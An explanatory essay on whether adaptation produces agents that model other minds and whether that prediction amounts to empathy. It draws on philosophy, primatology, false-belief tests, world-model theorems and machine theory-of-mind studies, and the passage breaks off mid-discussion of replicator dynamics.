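# Does adaptation produce minds that predict other minds, and does such prediction amount to empathy?

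## What does it mean to predict another agent, and what does it mean to empathise?

Theory of mind is the ability to predict or explain behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to the agent. Psychologists and philosophers have used "empathy" more loosely, for knowing what someone else feels, for feeling the same thing, and for caring about it. People often do all of these at once, so it is easy to assume that they are one ability, or that a mind good at predicting others will also be kind.

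Two hungry capuchin monkeys are in adjoining cages with a mesh between them, and only one has food. The primatologist Frans de Waal ran experiments of this sort in the 1990s and reported that the monkey with the food will choose to share it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, later built a computer model of the scene. It is much harder to tell what goes on in the monkey with the food before it shares than to see it share. It could be any of five things, alone or mixed.

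The watcher may simply have learned a pattern. A monkey that has gone all morning without food reaches through the mesh, and after a few such mornings the watcher can expect the hand and move its own food out of reach. It only needs to remember what tends to happen next, and can do so without any notion of hunger.

The watcher may instead attribute hunger to its partner. Nobody can see hunger, but a watcher that assumes its partner is hungry can predict behaviour it has never observed, such as the partner ignoring a toy and going for a nut. This is a simple form of theory of mind. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another thinks or feels, without necessarily sharing it or caring about it.

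The partner's distress may also spread to the watcher through emotional contagion, which is coming to share another's emotional state without necessarily knowing that it is the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives the example of someone who panics in a panicking crowd and experiences the panic as their own. In affective empathy, the watcher feels something like what its partner feels, because the partner feels it, and knows whose feeling it is. To know that, the watcher needs at least a rudimentary self-model, meaning a representation of its own body, states, decisions or future actions.

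Empathic concern, the last of these, is being motivated to improve another's condition for the other's sake rather than to relieve one's own distress. A monkey upset by its partner's cries may hand over food to stop the crying, but it could get the same relief by moving to the far end of the cage. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson (2009), in *These Things Called Empathy*, calls this self-centred upset personal distress and argues that it may not produce sensitive help when there is an easier way to end one's own discomfort. He cites evidence that parents at high risk of abusing a child more often report distress at seeing an infant cry, while parents at low risk report more sympathy and compassion.

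Concern can also occur without shared feeling. Detached recognition that somebody is in need might be enough for concern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whereas a person overwhelmed by shared distress may have no attention left for the sufferer.

Behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish these possibilities. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis of prosocial behavior* describes rhesus monkeys that refuse to pull a chain that brings them food if pulling it also shocks a companion, and rats that stop pressing a food lever when each press shocks a neighbour. Concern would explain the refusals, but so would contagion, if the other animal's reaction to the shock is itself unpleasant to witness.

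### Sympathy before empathy

The psychologist Edward Titchener coined the English word "empathy" in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Earlier writers said "sympathy", and two of them explained how it works in ways that still divide researchers.

David Hume sets out his account of sympathy in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In *Of the love of fame*, he argues that a person first infers another's passion from outward signs, such as the face and conversation, and so forms an "idea" of it, Hume's word for a faint copy of a feeling. The idea then becomes so lively that it turns into the passion itself. The added liveliness comes from each person's constant and lively impression of themselves, which enlivens their ideas of whatever resembles them or is close to them. People therefore sympathise more easily with relatives and countrymen than with strangers. Pitson,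 in *Sympathy and other selves*, points out that sympathy here is mostly a mechanism for passing feelings on, and not itself a feeling.

Adam Smith argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that even if our brother is on the rack, we cannot perceive what he suffers through our senses. We find out by imagining ourselves in his place, which gives us a weaker version of his pain. Smith accepts the odd consequence that we can sympathise with feelings nobody has. For example, we feel anguish for a man who has lost his reason, though he laughs and sings. The modern name for the predictive half of this idea is simulation, which means predicting another agent by running one's own decision or emotion machinery on that agent's situation.

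Hume and Smith disagree about whether we know what another person feels before we feel anything ourselves. Hume thinks the knowledge comes first and the feeling follows in a further step, which can be weaker when the person is distant from us or unlike us. Smith thinks we learn what the person feels by imagining the feeling ourselves, so understanding them already involves some feeling.

Batson's survey of the literature found that researchers had used "empathy" for eight different states. His example is a friend who breaks down over lunch and explains that she has just lost her job. You might know how she feels, start to cry with her, feel sorry for her, or worry about your own job. Researchers have called each of these responses empathy.

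| What the observer does | Other names for it |
|---|---|
| Knows the other's thoughts and feelings | Cognitive empathy |
| Takes on the other's posture, or matches the other's neural response | Motor mimicry, imitation |
| Comes to feel as the other feels | Emotional contagion, affective empathy, sympathy |
| Projects themselves into the other's situation, as a painter might with a dead tree | *Einfühlung*, aesthetic empathy |
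| Imagines how the other thinks and feels | Perspective taking |
| Imagines how they themselves would think and feel in the other's place | Role taking, simulation |
| Feels distress at the sight of suffering | Personal distress, empathic distress |
| Feels for the one who suffers | Empathic concern, compassion, pity, sympathy |

Batson sorts these states by two questions researchers ask about empathy. The first is how people know what another person thinks and feels. The top row is that knowledge, and the next five rows are candidate explanations for it. The second is why people respond to suffering with care, and the bottom two rows provide most of the answer. He insists that the eight are separate states, not parts of one thing. Zaki and colleagues (2016), in *Empathy*, treat empathy as a single construct with related components, and researchers still dispute which of the states should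 be called empathy.

### Testing for a theory of mind

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase "theory of mind" through their work with a chimpanzee. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, they proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called it a theory because nobody observes these states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour.

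Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old with long experience of laboratory tasks. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, such as ones that hung too high or lay outside the bars. The trainer paused the tape, gave her two photographs, and left the room while she chose. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

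Premack and Woodruff considered several explanations for this. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence. She might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do, which they called "empathy", another sense of the word. Or she might have credited him with a desire for the bananas and some knowledge of how to get them, the explanation they favoured.

A further test gave evidence against the idea that Sarah was only putting herself in the man's place. When the man on the tape was Keith, her favourite trainer, she chose the good outcome all eight times. When he was a man for whom she showed no affection, she chose it two times out of eight, and otherwise picked failures and mishaps, such as the man sprawled on the floor under the cement blocks. If she had been choosing what she would do, the man's identity should have made no difference. Sarah may well have understood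 what the second man wanted, but this does not seem to have made her wish him well. Premack and Woodruff caution, however, that picking a photograph of an accident is very different from wanting to cause one.

Researchers took decades to find even a partial answer to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that research on apes had made no substantial progress. Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still describes false-belief understanding in apes and monkeys as doubtful.

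False beliefs became the standard test because the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others raised a problem in reply to Premack and Woodruff. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates the problem with a piece of chocolate. If the chocolate is in a basket and a hungry animal is searching for food, an observer can predict that it will look in the basket just by knowing where the chocolate is, without considering what the animal believes. The observer has to consider the animal's beliefs when they differ from reality, and Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test around such a case in 1983.

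Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, simplified the false-belief task into the version most people now know. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. A child who predicts from Sally's belief points to the basket, and one who predicts from the marble's actual location points to the box. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story.

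All 61 children in the experiment answered the control questions correctly. When asked where Sally would look for her marble, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed, all by pointing to where the marble actually was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues took this as evidence of a specific difficulty in representing beliefs, because the autistic children had a higher average mental age than the children with Down's syndrome.

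A child who fails the test may still understand something about other minds. Bloom and German note that three-year-olds, who usually fail it, also fail when asked what an out-of-date photograph shows, which doesn't require reasoning about beliefs. Two-year-olds are more likely to name a toy on a high shelf and point to it if their parent was absent when it was put there, so they already keep some track of who knows what. Passing the test is informative, but it doesn't show how a child will use the ability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists friendship, lying and deception among the things that theory of mind affects in childhood.

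Attributions of this kind can nest, as in "Mary knows that John thinks he will win". Recursion depth is the number of nested steps. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

### Adaptation and reward

Adaptation is any process that fits an agent to its environment, and a watcher could acquire its predictions through several such processes. In natural selection, individuals with some inherited trait leave more descendants, so the trait spreads through the population over generations. In individual learning, an individual learns from its own experience within its lifetime. In cultural learning, it learns from others, by imitation or teaching, what it would otherwise have to find out alone. In machine training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a system until its outputs score better on some measure.

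These processes also build on one another. Selection may have made sweet things taste good to a monkey, while the monkey learns which fruit is sweet. Any of these processes might produce a world model, which is information inside an agent that the agent, or someone inspecting it, can use to predict how the environment will respond to actions. For the monkey with the food, that environment includes the partner behind the mesh.

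Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error. It serves both as a theory of how animals learn and as a method of machine training. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

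In Yoshida and Man's simplest model, the agent with the food can eat it, which sets its own energy to high, or pass it, which sets its partner's energy to high. The agent's reward is the fall in its "drive", a measure of how far its body is from the desired state. Drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and about 3.0 when energy is low, so a hungry agent that eats gets a reward of roughly 2.9, multiplied by a scaling constant. It gets no reward for passing the food, because the calculation doesn't include its partner's hunger. When Yoshida and Man let the agent observe its partner's energy directly, it still rarely passed the food. It shared frequently only when they added half of the partner's drive to its own.

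No agent can try everything, so it helps to estimate how rewarding an untried situation would be. A reward model is a learned function that makes this estimate. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Steven Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default*, describes this as an ordinary prediction task, which uses the situations the agent has met and the rewards that followed to predict the reward in a new situation.

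Self-interest does not always rule out sharing. If each monkey instead has a piece of food worth 1 to itself and 3 to the other, and both decide at the same moment whether to pass it or keep it, they face a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, the watcher's payoff comes first.

| | Partner passes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Watcher passes** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Watcher keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

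If the two meet only once, each player gets more by keeping, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two self-interested players therefore end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Predicting the other's choice perfectly doesn't help either player.

Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the partner passes in the first round and then copies the watcher's previous move. A watcher that always passes can expect 30 in total, while one that always keeps can expect 13. Prediction is very useful here, because a watcher that foresees the copying will pass its food every round in order to get more food for itself.

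The first question is whether the ability to predict other agents arises from adaptation, and how it relates to an agent's model of itself. The second is whether such prediction brings feeling with others or concern for them. Even if adaptation reliably produces good predictors, they may not care about others, since an agent can use what it knows about its partner's hunger for any purpose, including guarding its own food better. Byrnes imagines someone who is very good at imagining herself in other people's situations and uses the skill to capture and torture them. Prediction would bring concern only if knowing a feeling involved having some of it, as Smith thought, and if having it then moved the knower to help.

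## Why would adapting to a changing world produce models of it?

If agents could cope with a changing world without modelling it, there would be little reason to expect adaptation to produce models of other agents. The cyberneticists Conant and Ashby made an early attempt to prove that coping requires a model in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that holds a system steady against disturbances, such as a thermostat or an air traffic controller. They argued that a regulator can be both fully successful and simple only if it is a model of the thing it regulates.

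### The good regulator theorem

One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird comes at different angles and the wind changes, and the hunter has to adjust his aim so that he hits it every time. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it is highest when all the outcomes are equally likely. The best regulator is the one that makes it as low as possible. This is a strange measure of success on its own, since a hunter who misses every bird also achieves an entropy of zero.

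The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways, which lead to different outcomes. If one outcome occurs 60% of the time and the other 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Favoring the response that leads to the more common outcome might change the split to 70% and 30%, which would lower the entropy to 0.88 bits. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome from each state. Several responses may produce that outcome, but the simplest such regulator uses only one of them, so anyone who knows the state of the system can work out the response. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They concluded that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

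John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he has seen. Conant and Ashby prove only that the regulator's response depends on the system's state in a fixed way. A regulator that just copied the state would count as a model, and copying is easy because the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count too. For example, a doorstop would count as a model of the wind because it holds the door open however the wind blows.

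Artificial life research also provides apparent counterexamples. Researchers in the field have built many simple lifelike systems that perform their tasks with no obvious model, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025). Their theorem is about how an observer can interpret an agent that succeeds at regulation.

Wentworth repairs the original theorem by adding a delay between learning and acting. For example, a monkey might explore a valley in the morning and only find out at noon what it needs, such as water, fruit or a tall tree to escape a leopard. What it remembers from the morning has to serve all of these needs. Wentworth assumes that the monkey makes the best possible decisions while storing as little as it can, and that its possible needs are varied enough that, for any two different beliefs about the valley, at least one need would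 call for different actions. If the monkey stored too little, it would choose badly for some need, and if it stored anything irrelevant, it would waste memory. Wentworth proves that its memory must then be equivalent to a probability distribution over the possible states of the valley, given what it saw. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model, though real animals rarely make perfect decisions or store the bare minimum.

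### Environmental complexity

In *Naturalism and teleology*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) had already made a related proposal about living things. His environmental complexity thesis is that cognition has the function of enabling an agent to deal with environmental complexity. *Adaptive plasticity*, a later chapter of the same book, describes an organism whose environment can be in several states, where the right choice depends on the state. The *Times Higher Education* review of the book pointed out that the thesis doesn't depend on any particular theory of how cognition works. In 2017, Godfrey-Smith still saw value in the thesis, but thought he had been wrong to present it as an externalist theory, one that explains what is inside an organism by what is outside.

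Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, work out when natural selection would favour using information at all. They consider a jellyfish that always swims briskly, which protects it from predators but burns energy. A mutant with touch receptors could slow down when it senses no predator, though it would sometimes do so at the wrong moment. The mutant does better if

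B × (chance of resting when safe) − C × (chance of missing a predator) > cost of the receptors

where B is what it would gain by resting whenever it is safe, and C is what it would lose by missing every predator. Both take account of how often predators are around.

As an invented example, suppose B is 1.6, C is 2, and the receptors give the right answer 70% of the time whether or not there is a predator. The left side is 1.6 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.52, so the receptors are worth having if their burden on the jellyfish is less than that. If resting saves less energy and B is only 0.4, the left side is −0.32, and the jellyfish should ignore its receptors and keep swimming. Turner and colleagues define complexity as B divided by C, so an environment is complex when both kinds of mistake do about the same harm. Complexity is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

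They found, however, that information can also be useful in fairly regular environments if the animal has the right bias. If B is still 0.4 but the jellyfish flees at the faintest touch, the same receptors would let it rest in only 20% of safe moments, but it would miss just 3% of predators. The left side then becomes slightly positive (0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02).

The environmental complexity thesis may explain why animals respond to their surroundings, but explaining why they would model the world takes a further argument. A jellyfish that flees when touched, for example, hardly has a model of its world.

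### Adapting to shifts in the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) argue in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must learn a world model to perform well under many changes. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the barometer is low will do well in ordinary conditions, though records of readings and rainfall alone, however many, can't show whether the needle affects the rain or the other way round. But if a child pushes the needle down, the person will make a good decision only if they know that the needle doesn't cause rain. A causal model can predict the effects of such interventions as well as correlations.

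Richens and Everitt measure performance by regret, which is how much worse an agent does on average than the best possible policy would. They consider interventions that alter a variable without regard to the others, such as fixing the needle at "low" or moving every reading up by one, and random mixtures of these. They prove that anyone who knows an agent's best decisions under all such changes can reconstruct the causal network of everything that affects its utility. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, which make up a vanishing fraction of the possibilities. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

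The reconstruction works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the chance of rain is 20%, and an agent that knows this can bet at even odds on rain or no rain. An experimenter who doesn't know the chance of rain tells the agent that someone will make it rain with probability q, and will otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half when q is 0.375. The experimenter can raise q until the agent switches its bet from no rain to rain, and work back from 0.375 to 20%.

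This theorem assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the parts of the environment that matter to it, so it leaves out most of what animals do. It applies to a weather forecaster, whose forecasts don't change the weather, but not to a monkey deciding whether to hand over a nut.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues extended the argument to agents whose actions change their environment. They make the following assumptions:

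- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
- The agent does not choose at random.

The agent has to achieve goals that each consist of a sequence of sub-goals in a set order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For a failure rate of δ, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

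Let P be the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, and P̂ an observer's estimate of it, calculated only from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer can always find an estimate for which

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.022 at depth 1,001. Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode an accurate model if it stays within that rate on deep enough goals.

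For example, suppose a monkey can shake a branch, and each shake has a 30% chance of dropping a nut. The observer doesn't know this figure. The observer asks the monkey to shake the branch ten times and lets it choose between two goals, getting at most r nuts or getting more than r. The monkey's first action must show which goal it has chosen. The observer repeats this for different values of r.

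| r | Chance of at most r nuts | Chance of more than r nuts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | More than r |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than r |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most r |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

With ten shakes, a monkey that always chooses the better option switches at r = 3. It would make the same choices for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the observer learns that the true probability is in that range. With 100 shakes, the monkey switches at r = 30, and the range narrows to between about 0.296 and 0.306. A monkey with a failure rate of 0.4 could switch at r = 2 in the ten-shake version, because the worse option there is still just over 60% as good as the better one. This is why the observer's estimate gets worse as the failure rate rises.

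The result doesn't apply to agents that only have one-step goals. If a monkey has to get a nut with its next shake and can choose between two branches, it only needs to know which branch is better. It will choose the same one whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that even when an agent is perfect at such goals, an observer can't narrow down any of the transition probabilities from its choices. An observer can learn more from the nut-counting goals because they make the monkey compare a branch's chance of dropping a nut with a number, rather than with another branch's chance. The watcher that has only learned to move its food when a hand comes through the mesh may not need to know any more than a one-step agent does.

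Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

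Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy contains the information in its model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use "world model" loosely, for anything from video generators to policies that contain a model only implicitly. The theorem guarantees only an implicit model. It also guarantees less causal knowledge than Richens and Everitt's theorem. An agent can reach new goals perfectly in a familiar world even if its policy doesn't reveal which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it needs to know this to adapt when the world itself changes.

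*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. In a fully visible environment, the proof for randomising agents applies only if their failure rate is below one half. In the nut tree example, a monkey that tosses a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" succeeds half the time, whatever the tree is like. Since that is at least half of the best possible chance, its failure rate on these goals is no more than one half, even if it knows nothing about the tree. Below that limit, randomising makes the model harder to read but can't remove it. For P = 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the error is at most 0.074 for a randomising agent, compared with 0.048 for one that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also proves that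 an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

### From the world to other minds

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that animals could need world models even without social pressure. The proof uses only simple navigation tasks for a lone agent. An animal that had to get such tasks right the first time, perhaps because failure meant death, would need a world model that could support abilities such as imagination and reasoning about intentions, which some theories say evolved because of the demands of social life. This argument may be a good explanation of world models in general, but a lone agent's world contains no one else, so its model can't include other minds.

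Other agents are part of the environment, so the theorem applies to them up to a point. Suppose the monkey's goals include getting its partner to hand back at least three nuts in ten exchanges. To choose well between goals like this, its policy must reflect how likely the partner is to hand back a nut. But the theorem assumes that this probability stays fixed, when it can change as the partner learns. The original version also assumes that the monkey can see everything the probability depends on, which would include the partner's hunger.

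A model that meets these conditions may still not attribute any beliefs to the partner. It could be a table of what the partner tends to do in each situation. If the situations include whether the partner was looking when someone moved a nut, the table would give the right answer in a false-belief test. But it would be enormous, and useless in any situation missing from it. Attributing beliefs and desires is a more compact way to predict, because a few of them cover many situations. The theorems don't establish whether an agent that learns to predict others will do so this way.

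In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of other artificial agents, and looked in it for a model of those agents. The agents moved around mazes of 11 by 11 squares, searching for coloured objects. The network received a record of an agent's behaviour in some past mazes and summarised the agent's character as a short list of numbers. It combined this with a summary of what the agent had done so far in the current maze to predict what the agent would do next. The researchers gave the network no information about what an agent wanted or could see.

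When an agent had taken a long route to an orange object, the network predicted that the agent would also go for orange in a new maze. When an agent had taken the shortest route to a green object, the network predicted that the agent would go for whatever was nearby. Among agents that could see but had no memory, the network distinguished two groups that the researchers had not expected, one that followed the wall on its right and one that followed the wall on its left.

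For the false-belief test, each agent could see only a 5-by-5 window around itself, and had to visit a starred square before collecting its favourite object. When it reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the other four objects would instantly swap places. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the network on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others. They then staged a version of the Sally and Anne story, in which an agent saw its favourite object, a blue one, and walked away to the star, where it might or might not be close enough to see a swap. Agents that saw the blue object move mostly stopped turning back for it, while agents that were too far away turned back as if nothing had happened. The network, whose input showed the whole maze, predicted both behaviours, even when it was trained without swaps, although it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect an agent.

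Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a theory of mind that represents others' beliefs can arise just from observing competent agents. A simpler explanation would also fit these results. The network may have learned that an agent's next action depends almost entirely on the objects near it and the places it has been. That rule gives the right answer about unseen swaps without treating the agent as mistaken. The network also couldn't report what an agent believed. To get such reports, the researchers trained the agents to report their own beliefs about where things were, and then trained a network to predict those reports. The training rewarded only accurate prediction, so it gave the network no reason to care whether an agent found its object.

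*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in everyday life we often predict what people will do without considering their beliefs at all. When someone steps onto a pedestrian crossing, we can predict that they will walk to the other side even if we don't know where they are going or why. The paper's method, ROTE, treats people as if they were following scripts. A language model is given a person's past actions and writes many short programs that might produce them. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the programs by how well they fit those actions.

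Each program predicts one action at every step, with a small allowance for error. If the allowance is 10% and there are six possible actions, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five has a probability of 0.02. Suppose two programs seemed equally likely at first, and one has predicted all five of a person's moves while the other has missed one. The first program is now 45 times as likely as the second (0.9 / 0.02).

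Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where players move coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling clockwise or collecting all the green blocks, and recorded 1,000 runs of artificial agents following them. They also asked ten people to act out the scripts. ROTE predicted both the agents and the people more accurately than three other methods did: a neural network that imitated past behaviour, a language model that predicted the next action directly, and a method that inferred the player's beliefs, goals and desires. In a further study, 25 people watched 20 steps of someone else's play and predicted the next five moves, and ROTE was about as accurate as they were. It did better than people on repetitive scripts such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but worse when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

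These results show that scripts predict people well when those people are following scripts, as Jha and colleagues had asked the players to do. ROTE also outperformed the other methods in a simulated household, where agents controlled by language models did chores. But it did much worse there when the researchers restricted it to a rigid script format instead of open-ended code. They suggest that methods that infer goals and beliefs may suit such settings better.

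The line between a script and a belief is not sharp. Jha and colleagues argue that if a belief is just a disposition to act, then working out the internal states that drive someone's actions amounts to working out their beliefs. A program for Sally could store the place where she last saw her marble and send her there, and it would pass the false-belief test. Whether this stored place counts as a belief seems to depend on what else the predictor can do with it. Someone who thinks Sally believes the marble is in the basket can also predict that she will tell a friend to look there and be surprised to find the basket empty. A program that only reproduces her walk to the basket can't predict either.

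## Is predicting other minds a product of natural selection or of learning?

Rabinowitz and colleagues' network learned to predict other agents just by watching them, so an agent doesn't have to inherit the ability. Natural selection may still have given animals a head start. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in *The social function of intellect* (1976) that primates owe their intelligence mainly to the difficulty of living with one another, an idea known as the social intelligence hypothesis.

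Humphrey was puzzled that apes can solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory but seem to have little use for such reasoning in the wild. He watched gorillas in the Virunga mountains for two months and saw them do little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, a seemingly inventive technique that they learn by trial and error or by copying others. A researcher who tried it himself could not work out in advance which probe to use or how to twiddle it, and had to learn by imitating an experienced chimpanzee.

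Humphrey concluded that the hard problems come from the rest of the group. A monkey gains from keeping its group together and from outmanoeuvring the others in it. To do both, it has to predict how they will respond to what it does, and they may change their tactics in turn, as chess players do. If the monkeys that are best at this have the most offspring, each generation faces cleverer opponents than the last, so selection favours becoming cleverer still. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet". He thought it would probably stop when settling social arguments took up too much time.

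### Brain size and social life

Robin Dunbar and others developed Humphrey's idea into the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains to cope with the demands of group life. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* defends a strict version, in which animals solve an ecological problem by living in close-knit groups and need large brains to hold those groups together.

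Researchers usually test the hypothesis by comparing species, and their results conflict. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* reports that fruit-eating primates have larger brains than leaf-eating ones, after controlling for body size and shared ancestry, and that measures of social life don't predict brain size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, object that the usual statistical methods assume that brains adapt instantly when a species changes its way of life. They allowed for slower adaptation and found that both diet and social life mattered. In their best model, which covered 128 species, leaf-eating, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size left unexplained.

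The answer also depends on how researchers measure brains. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses. Social life correlated with absolute brain volume and with the size of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, while diet correlated with brain size relative to the body. Diet and social life may also have worked together. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) links brain growth to living in large groups as a defence against predators, but finds that much growth was possible only in species that began to eat more fruit. Results outside the primates are also mixed. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports the hypothesis, while *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* is evidence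 against it in octopuses, squid and their relatives.

All this evidence is only loosely related to theory of mind, because a large brain is useful for many things. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) measured ability directly in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*. They tested 96 animals from six species and found that species living in larger groups did better on a social task but no better on a nonsocial one. This is closer to what Humphrey's argument predicts, though six species is a small sample.

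### When does deeper reasoning pay?

If Humphrey's ratchet always worked, selection would keep favouring deeper reasoning about what others think. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated this with agents of recursion depth 0 to 4. A depth-0 agent attributes no mental states to its opponent and keeps a running estimate of how likely each choice is. A depth-1 agent assumes that its opponent is a depth-0 agent and works out what that opponent has learned to expect. A depth-2 agent assumes that its opponent is one of these two kinds and infers which from the opponent's choices. Agents of depth 3 and 4 continue the pattern, always assuming that the opponent reasons less deeply than they do.

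Apart from their predictions, all the agents make decisions in the same way. From its prediction of the opponent's next move, an agent calculates the expected payoffs V₁ and V₀ of its two options. It then picks option 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(V₁ − V₀)/β))

where β controls how random its choices are.

In the competitive game, hide and seek, the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Suppose a monkey is about to hide a nut in one hand and thinks there is a 70% chance that its partner will pick the left. Hiding the nut in the left hand is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the right is worth 0.4. If β is 0.4, the monkey will choose the right hand 88% of the time. Now suppose the monkey has often hidden nuts in its right hand. A depth-0 partner will tend to pick the right, and a depth-1 monkey will foresee this and use its left.

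The coordination game was the "battle of the sexes", in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Here, the watcher prefers the fig tree and its partner prefers the nut tree. The watcher's payoff comes first.

| | Partner goes to fig tree | Partner goes to nut tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Watcher goes to fig tree** | 2, 0.5 | −1, −1 |
| **Watcher goes to nut tree** | −1, −1 | 0.5, 2 |

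Devaine and colleagues had agents of every depth play each other, and agents of the same depth, for 512 rounds, and repeated each simulation 500 times. In hide and seek, the deeper agent always won. Depth-0 agents were almost always wrong about what a depth-1 opponent would do next. But the deeper agent's winnings shrank as the gap in depth grew. A very deep agent predicts less accurately because it has to consider many more possible opponents. It therefore exploits a simple opponent less well than a slightly shallower agent would.

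In the coordination game, being the shallower player did no harm. Both players usually predicted each other well, and the highest scores went to depth-1 agents with deeper partners. Pairs of depth-0 agents failed to coordinate, and so did pairs of depth-1 agents. Pairs of depth-2 agents succeeded because one agent came to believe that its partner had depth 0 and the other that its partner had depth 1. Both were wrong, but these beliefs led them to behave like a depth-2 agent playing a depth-1 agent.

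Devaine and colleagues then used these scores to simulate natural selection with replicator dynamics, a standard model in which types that score above average become more common:

rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

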